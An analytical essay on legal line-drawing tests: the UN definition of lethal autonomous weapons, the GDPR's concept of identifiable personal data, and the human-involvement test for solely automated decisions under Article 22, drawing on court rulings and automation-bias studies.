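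The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the capability test. Harpy can search for radars by itself, so the main sentence covers it. But if a crew locates a particular radar and launches Harpy at it, people have determined the target, and the exclusion seems to apply. The same weapon could then be a LAWS in one launch and not in another. That may be sensible, because the danger varies with use, but an inspector could not tell from examining Harpy which rules would govern it. Each government will also normally be the first to judge whether its own officers determined the target.

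### When a human choice goes stale

The military case for the exclusion is that a person who has chosen a target has made the decision that matters. The US advisory body the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued that once a human authorises an attack on a target or group of targets, the remaining steps can run autonomously without anyone escaping responsibility. These steps may take place in seconds and far from any operator, so requiring a person to approve each one would make ordinary guided missiles useless.

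Sari also argues from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. This duty concerns the actual object attacked, so an attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives must still try to verify that the vehicle in the sensor's view is a rocket launcher and not, for example, an ice-cream van. A person who chooses the target in advance can complete this check before launch, but when the weapon chooses the target, part of the check can happen only after launch, and the weapon has to perform it. Sari therefore thinks that the exclusion draws the line in the right place.

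Ireland accepted most of the definition but called the second sentence a loophole. Its delegate said that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. The eight trucks on the road might be carrying soldiers at noon and fleeing families by three o'clock. The situation will almost certainly be unchanged when a missile arrives after two minutes, but it may have changed by the time a munition has circled for three hours, even though the officer determined a specific group in both cases.

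Brazil proposed to deal with this by adding a reference to time and circumstances, so that people would have to determine the situation in which the system engages the target as well as the target itself. In den Bosch changed this to a requirement that people also determine "the moment of engagement". He wanted to cover weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. Pakistan called this requirement the most important improvement in the draft, and read it as a second condition that a weapon must meet to fall outside the definition.

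Other delegations objected for that reason. Türkiye said that a loitering munition aimed at a human-chosen target would become a LAWS merely because it chose when to strike. Singapore pointed out that nobody can fix the exact moment at which a missile or torpedo will hit a moving ship. India feared that the wording would cover cruise missiles. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, which Brazil preferred, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the circumstances of a battle exactly, and wanted to add "anticipated".

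The objectors were right about the word "moment", which would have put an ordinary torpedo in the same category as a munition that waits for days. But their examples don't address Ireland's point, because the torpedo takes only minutes to arrive. A limit on how long a human choice remains valid would separate the torpedo from the waiting munition, although any number of minutes would be somewhat arbitrary and would suit some battlefields better than others. India proposed moving the issue to a later part of the text, on limits to the duration and area of an operation. But those limits apply only to LAWS, so they wouldn't cover a weapon that meets the exclusion.

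In den Bosch's understanding of 4 September explains what a specific group is, but does not state how long before an attack the group may be chosen. The easiest way to evade the definition is therefore to have an officer designate a formation and then give the weapon a long time to find it.

### Reservations and later changes

In a statement put on the record the same day, Türkiye said it would join the consensus because paragraph 25 was descriptive and left future understandings open. It also said that the report created no new legal obligations and that "must" in the text reflected only duties each state already had. Türkiye is not a party to the First Additional Protocol and did not want the report to bind it indirectly to that treaty's rules. It denied that references to control and human judgement required constant, direct human control, and it opposed using the group's work as the basis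 for a treaty.

The openness that Türkiye relied on comes from sub-paragraph C, which in the December draft allows for "potential modification" of the description and "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Cameroon valued this openness because technology will change. A government could also use it to seek exemptions for weapons it already owns. Czechia, for example, warned against automatically including air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets. These systems have to react faster than a person can, and they choose among incoming objects themselves, so the exclusion for human-chosen targets mostly does not cover them.

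There is a strong case for treating air defences separately, because they mostly shoot at missiles and have only seconds to do it. The American directive exempts many of them from senior review for this reason. But it sets no criteria for deciding which other systems deserve the same exemption, and the cluster munition talks suggest that governments will propose the ones they already stockpile.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128.

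### Control and human judgement

Governments that disagree about autonomous weapons could accept one description of them partly because meeting it doesn't make a weapon illegal. The December draft would prohibit LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, and LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Other LAWS would remain permissible, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

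The draft lists measures to achieve this. Governments should limit the types of target a system can engage autonomously, and the duration, area and number of those engagements. They should make sure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. A responsible chain of command must operate it. These measures address the problem of an outdated choice of target much more directly than the definition does, because an operator who launches a weapon for ten minutes over empty sea has far less to predict than one who launches it for a day over a town.

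But "context-appropriate" is a standard, and the draft doesn't say how much judgement is appropriate in which context. Sari reports that delegations repeatedly called the idea vague. One measure calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which could mean that a person must answer for the assessment or must carry out every part of it. Sari argues that under the second reading, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, because the target must be checked after launch and only the weapon is there to do it. The ICRC reads the law more strictly and holds that machines may not make legal determinations. In its view, users must be satisfied when they activate a weapon that every possible strike will be lawful, which in practice requires tight limits on time and place.

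The last week of talks weakened the text further. On 3 September, in den Bosch said he had removed a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria said, in the same United Nations transcript, that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. The December draft had required states not to make, acquire or transfer LAWS that they could not use lawfully.

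The wording on people also changed. The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgement", so "human" describes only the judgement. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching the word to both. The difference matters because a government could describe a software limit on a drone's flight area as control. At the preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference, Russia said that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

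The ICRC (2026) welcomed the July draft as a fair reflection of where governments agreed, but said that it still lacked several critical elements. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Such a ban would give governments much more reason to dispute how paragraph 25 applies. A government has little reason to argue over whether a weapon is a LAWS if it can keep the weapon by promising appropriate judgement. If it had to destroy the weapon instead, it would have a strong reason to claim that its officers determined a specific group of targets.

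Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, and many governments agreed. On 29 October, 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee voted in favour of moving to negotiations, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a draft mandate by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol.

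On 21 November 2026 the review conference agreed to further talks to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from one of them called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse.

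## Identifiability: the scope of data protection law

Data protection law also has to draw a line on a continuum, because some records are easier to trace to a person than others. A name and address identify someone at once, a hospital record without a name may take an afternoon to match to a patient, and a national average identifies nobody. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since 2018, either covers a record or does not. An organisation needs a legal ground for using personal data and has to keep it secure, but it has no duties under the GDPR for anonymous data.

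Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, part of the preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation holding the data or by another person, given the cost, time and technology available.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. A name isn't necessary. If many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" identifies that person. Data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification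 is insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

### Narrowing down a record

Suppose a hospital releases a record without a name. It describes a woman born on 14 March 1961 who lives in a postcode area of 20,000 people. About 10,000 of them are women. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 29,200 possible birth dates, so the expected number of other women with the same date is

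10,000 / 29,200 ≈ 0.34

The chance that no other woman fits the record is about e^−0.34, or 71 percent. The record therefore probably fits only one person, and anyone with a list of names, addresses and birth dates could find her. If the hospital gave only her year of birth, about 125 women would fit.

Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, used this method in 1997 to find the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in data that a state agency had released without names. She paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode area. In 2000 she estimated from the 1990 census that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87 percent of Americans.

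That figure was probably too high. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 61 percent for the 1990 census and 63 percent for the 2000 census. With month and year of birth instead of the full date, the figure fell to about 4 percent. In 2012 the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out that the voter roll covered only a little over half of Cambridge's residents, so an unregistered man could also have matched Weld's record. Newspapers had reported Weld's collapse and hospital stay, which made the match easier to confirm. The percentages measure how many people are unique, and someone working from an incomplete list would identify fewer people than that.

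### The American list

The US health privacy rule, issued in 2000 under HIPAA, gives hospitals and insurers two ways to take records outside its scope. One is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, licence plates, internet addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. They must cut dates to the year, and can keep the first three digits of a postcode only if the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 people. They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The other way is to have a statistical expert determine, and document, that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small".

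Under the first method, the hospital's record would describe a woman born in 1961 who lives in a much larger area. If that area has 400,000 people, about 2,500 women fit the description. The list works well against the kind of matching Sweeney did. In a 2011 study for the US health department, Kwok and Lafky tried to identify the patients in about 15,000 records that complied with the list, and identified two.

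The list also gives certainty. A clerk can apply it without a statistician, and two hospitals with the same file should get the same result. But it requires removing exact dates even when researchers need them to follow an outbreak and the risk is negligible.

The list is also out of date. It names fax numbers but not genomes or a phone's location history. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek and colleagues inferred men's surnames by comparing markers on their Y chromosomes with entries on genealogy websites. This works because sons usually inherit both their Y chromosome and their surname from their fathers. They estimated that the method would reveal the surnames of about 12 percent of white American men. They identified nearly 50 people in public research collections by also using family trees, age and state, the last two of which the list allows. The last of the list's 18 items is "any other unique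 identifying number, characteristic, or code", and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a genome. This kind of catch-all helps the list keep up with new techniques, but the clerk has to use judgement again.

### Whose means count?

Recital 26 mentions the means "another person" might use to identify someone, which left it unclear whether data are personal for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the individual. The question reached the EU's highest court after Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued to stop federal websites from storing visitors' internet addresses. Many of these addresses were dynamic, changing from one connection to the next. The websites could not tell who was using a dynamic address, but the internet provider could.

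The Court of Justice of the EU held in its *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (*Breyer*, 2016) that a visitor's dynamic IP address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's information. German law seemed to provide such means, because after a cyberattack the operator could go to the authorities, who could get the visitor's name from the provider. The Court added that a means does not count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate effort. The provider's information therefore counted only because this particular operator could obtain it.

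The next major case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes, a practice called pseudonymisation, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the key linking codes to names. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

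The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, ruled against the SRB in 2020, and the EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023 (Chiara, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, 2025). On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment (IDPC, the Maltese regulator, *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025).

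The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder, so a recipient that can't identify anyone may treat them as anonymous. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects the data, and the comments were personal data for the SRB then. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte as a recipient of the comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

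The judgment also dealt with transfers of data to others. Suppose the hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that cannot identify the patients. The records remain personal data for the hospital but may be anonymous for the institute. If the institute then passes them to an insurer that can match them with its customers, they become personal data for the insurer. On the EDPB's reading of the case, that second transfer makes the records personal data for the institute as well.

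### "The law of everything"

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova argued in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that the European definition of personal data would eventually cover almost all information. Her example was Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven where the city and its partners used sensors to predict trouble. If the weather helps predict how visitors will behave, and somebody acts on the prediction, even rainfall data might relate to those visitors. She warned that nobody could comply with or enforce the law if its demanding duties applied to everything. But she did not want a narrower definition, because she thought the harms were real. She suggested looking for protections that don't depend on whether data are personal.

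One reply is that, to count as personal data, information must both relate to a person and make that person identifiable. A rainfall reading may affect how the police treat a crowd, but it doesn't distinguish one person in the crowd from another. The EDPB also limits the first condition, so that information mainly about an object relates to a person through its effects only if there is a concrete possibility of that person being treated differently. Taxi locations collected to plan routes meet this test because they also show when a driver takes a break.

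This answers the weather example fairly well. It is less help with a village sports club, whose membership list is plainly personal data but poses little risk. Only some of the GDPR's duties become lighter as risk falls. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Germany asked for low-risk processing, smaller companies and some non-commercial activities to fall outside the GDPR where European and international law allow. Changing the meaning of "identifiable" would not help the club, because its list consists of names.

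### The Commission's attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would also reword the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person. The Commission presented this as a clarification of the case law, and on this point the proposal matched the SRB judgment.

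The proposal differed from the judgment on data passed to third parties. Its explanatory recital, reprinted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), says that passing information to someone who can identify the person makes it personal "only for those third parties". In the hospital example, the GDPR would bind the insurer but not the institute, even while the institute was handing over the records. A data broker could then avoid the law by never holding the key. The EDPB's draft guidelines close the simplest version of this loophole, because a company that processes data on another's behalf is judged by the other company's means of identifying people. That rule would not cover a broker acting on its own behalf.

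The Commission also wanted the power to specify, through implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both changes in February 2026. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition should state "what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission should not decide by implementing act what counts as personal data, because this directly affects the scope of the law. In support of the power, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned against letting the body that enforces a law define its scope alone. Both concerns are reasonable, since whoever writes the technical criteria largely decides which data the GDPR covers. The AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power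 over the threshold for training compute, but Parliament or the Council can block a change to that threshold.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a draft on 20 February 2026 that removed both the new definition and the Commission's power. France and Poland welcomed the deletion of the definition. Germany had wanted the SRB ruling written into the law but took seriously the concern that the Commission's wording did not properly reflect the case law. In April, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's presidency added an article requiring the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

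The Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reversed the Commission's position on transfers. It states that data can become personal for both the sender and the recipient when the recipient has the means to identify someone. The digital rights group EDRi still had reservations, arguing in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that pseudonymised data often remain identifiable once companies combine them, and that an explanatory recital could encourage too generous a reading of the SRB ruling.

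*Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported in August that member states still disagreed. Germany and Sweden wanted the definition to exclude information when an organisation can't identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position, which keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), though the German objections it describes were about cookies. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only then. As of December 2026, the GDPR's definition is unchanged.

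### A status that depends on the holder

The European test can adapt to new technology without being amended. When researchers learned to find surnames from Y chromosomes, European regulators did not need to add genomes to a list, because the new method was another means somebody might be reasonably likely to use. The EDPB notes that identification tends to become easier over time, and that anonymous data become personal again once the risk of identification is no longer insignificant. A relative test also reduces overreach by sparing organisations from the law's duties over data they can't trace to anyone.

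The drawback is that a file's status can change when it moves, or even while it stays on the same server, if somebody else publishes a dataset that makes matching possible. An inspector can't tell from the file alone whether the GDPR covers it, just as the Harpy could be a LAWS in one launch and not in another. The inspector also needs to know what else the holder has and whom it could ask for help. Even official advice on one case may not apply to another. In a letter about plans to make Google share anonymised search data with competitors, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), cautioned that the same measures might not achieve anonymity in other circumstances.

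The holder usually makes the first assessment, and it has an interest in understating its means of identifying people. It can change the result most easily by leaving the key with another company and promising not to ask for it. The EDPB's draft makes this harder by not counting a contractual promise as a legal prohibition, and by counting a technique as a likely means if the holder could easily hire someone else to carry it out. The draft also cautions against relying on a holder's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change.

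Organisations that want more certainty can use the draft's simplified assessment, which ignores differences between holders. They check whether anyone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. If no one could, the data are safe to treat as anonymous, but an organisation using this method may protect data that the law would let it treat as anonymous. American hospitals face a similar choice between the list and the expert, although the simplified European method still requires technical analysis, while checking data against the American list of 18 items does not.

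## "Solely automated": the human involvement test in European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR limits the decisions a machine may take with personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has serious consequences for them. The word "solely" makes this a human involvement test, because the right applies only if no person took a real part in the decision.

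### A rule from 1978

France's data protection act of 6 January 1978 contained two versions of the rule. A court judging someone's conduct could not base its decision even partly on automated processing that produced a profile of the person's character. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

European law adopted the weaker version in Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which covered significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. Explaining a draft of the directive in 1992, the European Commission worried that human decision-makers would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective results and abdicate their own responsibility. But the word "solely" seemed to leave those decision-makers outside the rule.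 In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score led to an automated decision only if the lender relied on it without further examination, so the rule did not apply if a person still had to take the final decision.

Article 22 replaced Article 15 in May 2018. It kept the word "solely" but dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate someone's personality or conduct, so it can also cover a fine that a computer issues based on a speed camera's reading.

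### The three conditions

There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". Cancelling a welfare benefit has a legal effect. Refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant usually has a similarly significant one. Most targeted advertising doesn't, although regulators make an exception for cases such as gambling advertisements aimed at people in financial trouble.

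An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The GDPR also requires the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Regulators read the article as a ban with exceptions, so a person does not have to object before the ban applies.

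If any of the three conditions is missing, these duties do not apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does. The second condition is the easiest to change, because a company only has to add a person.

### The token reviewer

Suppose a bank's software recommends accepting or refusing 400 loan applications a day, and one employee confirms each recommendation. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the employee has 72 seconds per application. If they see only a score and a green or red light, they also have no grounds for disagreeing. The decisions are then not literally "solely" automated, but the results are the same as they would be without the employee. The same would be true of payments confirmed with the bookkeeper's "approve all" button.

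The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, said in guidelines it revised in February 2018 that a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's results without actually influencing them doesn't count as human involvement.

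An employment scheme in Poland shows why formal authority to override software is not enough. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). Clerks had little time, and some feared trouble from their supervisors if they disagreed with the software.

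But a reviewer who changes few results may still be checking them. If software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches ten, the reviewer changes one percent of the results. The rate is the same if the software makes only ten mistakes and the reviewer catches them all. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, an inspector would need to know how many mistakes there were to catch, perhaps by planting some.

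### The Uber and Ola drivers

In the Uber case, the company had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal, accusing them of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that a specialist team in Kraków investigated before anyone lost an account. A district court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, accepted this in March 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. Uber had also dismissed the drivers without giving them a chance to put their side. In related rulings the same day, the court found that drivers were entitled to information about how Uber's software allocated rides and set fares. Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability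 scores". In October 2023 a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still had not given two of the drivers an adequate explanation.

The appeal court made Uber prove that a person had taken a real part in the decision, and this burden of proof matters as much as the definition. A dismissed driver can't know whether somebody in Kraków spent an hour on the file or five seconds. Uber can record what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed, and it has a reason to do so if it loses without those records.

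The EU's Platform Work Directive, a later law for this industry, requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Platforms must also give the people who oversee their software the training and authority they need to override it, and the directive protects those people from dismissal for doing so. This protection addresses the fear the Polish clerks described. But a court may still have to decide whether someone who clicks "confirm" has taken a decision.

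### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells these scores to banks, shops and telephone companies. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

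The Court of Justice of the EU ruled against this argument in Case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation. Nobody disputed that a computer produced the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly.

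The Court wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the lender took a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but would owe no explanation under Article 22 because it had not taken a decision. The lender could also have an employee sign each refusal, and then Article 22 would apply to neither company.

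After *SCHUFA*, that signature no longer protects the agency. The Court still asks whether processing is "solely" automated, but it applies the question to the score, and a person's later involvement makes no difference if that person draws strongly on the score. In effect, the Court added a test of how much influence the machine has, a test that some American laws state explicitly.

The ruling also created a problem for companies that only supply scores. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two lenders. One refuses nearly everyone below 60, while the other treats the score as one of ten factors and often lends to people who score 50. The agency has taken an automated decision about the first lender's applicants but probably not about the second's, even though it made the same calculation for both. It may not know how either lender uses the score. The Court also did not say how heavily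 a lender must rely on a score for the agency to have taken a decision. Refusal in "almost all cases" was enough, but it is hard to predict how a court would treat a lender that refuses 70 percent of applicants with low scores.

An agency covered by Article 22 must rely on one of the article's exceptions, which fit scoring poorly. The agency usually has no contract with the person it scores, and someone who has to accept scoring to get a flat or a telephone hardly consents freely. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national provision on scoring could authorise the practice, but the German court had already expressed serious doubts that the provision was compatible with EU law.

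On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that its reasoning could apply beyond credit, for example to AI that sorts job applications for an employer or selects patients for a medical study. The commissioner added that the people who make the final decision need expertise and enough time to question the machine's suggestion.

In February 2025 the Court ruled in C-203/22 that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy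 against the woman's interest in an explanation.

### Do reviewers correct machines?

Experiments mostly suggest that regulators are optimistic in assuming that a competent person with authority will notice when a machine is wrong. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent.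 After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The doctors had full authority to ignore the model and more relevant training than most people who review automated decisions get.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a larger study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, comes closer to the decisions that Article 22 covers. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not remove its bias. The fair system made decisions less biased, but participants' own prejudices still influenced those decisions.

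Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions to some extent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists classified 80 percent of scans correctly, and very experienced ones 82 percent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 percent, even though the radiologists could see the scans themselves.

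These experiments probably exaggerate the danger in some respects. A hospital would soon stop using a system that was wrong on 12 scans out of 40, and people may take less care when no real patient or applicant is involved. People may also defer to any advice, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. This weakens the claim that people are especially deferential to machines, but a reviewer who defers to human and machine advice equally may still miss a machine's mistake.

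### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, concludes that laws should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard in itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. By assuming that they can, the policies offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was overseeing the algorithm.

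Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it puts the system into use. He wants the public to then be able to review that justification. He doesn't want to remove people from decisions.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) gives a more hopeful view of reviewers. It studies a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike the loan officer who sees only a green or red light, they had other evidence to compare with the score, because they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's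 records.

The design of the screen also affects how often people accept wrong suggestions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked the system less. An employer who wants fast decisions might remove these steps.

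*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for effective human oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. A tired reviewer can fail the third condition, and one whose bonus depends on speed can fail the fourth, even if both have the authority and competence that regulators require.

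The hotline study shows that reviewers can catch mistakes, but Green is right that lawmakers shouldn't assume they will. His remedy is also compatible with the more hopeful research, since both support testing an organisation's reviewers. European law requires a company to describe its reviewers' authority and training, but not to measure how many mistakes they find. A company could measure this quite cheaply by mixing a few known errors into the reviewers' daily work.

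### Britain's new definition

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The regulators' position that token human review does not count is now in the statute, so a British company can no longer argue that any human participation is enough.

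The Act also relaxes the rules that apply once a decision counts as solely automated. For most personal data, a company no longer needs a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to make such a decision. It can usually rely on its own legitimate interests, as it can for other uses of data. An employer may therefore let software reject job applicants without human review, provided that it tells the applicants about the decision and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Restrictions similar to the old ones still apply to sensitive data, such as information on health or religion.

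This reduces but doesn't remove the incentive to invent a reviewer. A company can automate openly, but it avoids having to offer those safeguards if it successfully claims meaningful human involvement, and it is still the first to judge what counts as "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular cases do or don't involve a person meaningfully. These regulations could settle doubtful cases quickly, but ministers could also use them to exempt favoured industries without a new act.

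The larger burden falls on applicants. Before the reform, companies had to find a legal justification before automating a decision. Now applicants often have to notice that something went wrong and ask for a human reviewer, who is as subject to automation bias as any other.

### The proposal to turn the right into a permission

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would also have rewritten Article 22. A draft from the Council of the EU reprints the proposed wording, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. These exceptions are the same as in the current article, but EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the new wording would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions and weaken the article as a safeguard.

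Logically, "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" cover the same decisions. The wording could still influence a court in a doubtful case, since courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly. The proposal's other change, which was more important, would have allowed a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

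A bank may prefer to use software for small loan decisions that its staff could make. Regulators read "necessary" strictly, so the bank has difficulty using the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the Commission's text, the availability of a loan officer would not count against the bank. EDRi feared that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Commission justified the change on grounds of legal certainty. This argument has some merit, because a person could in theory take almost any decision that software takes, and hardly any company could use the exception if that alone ruled it out.

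The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted to keep the prohibition in principle but agreed that the law should clarify when automation is necessary for a contract.

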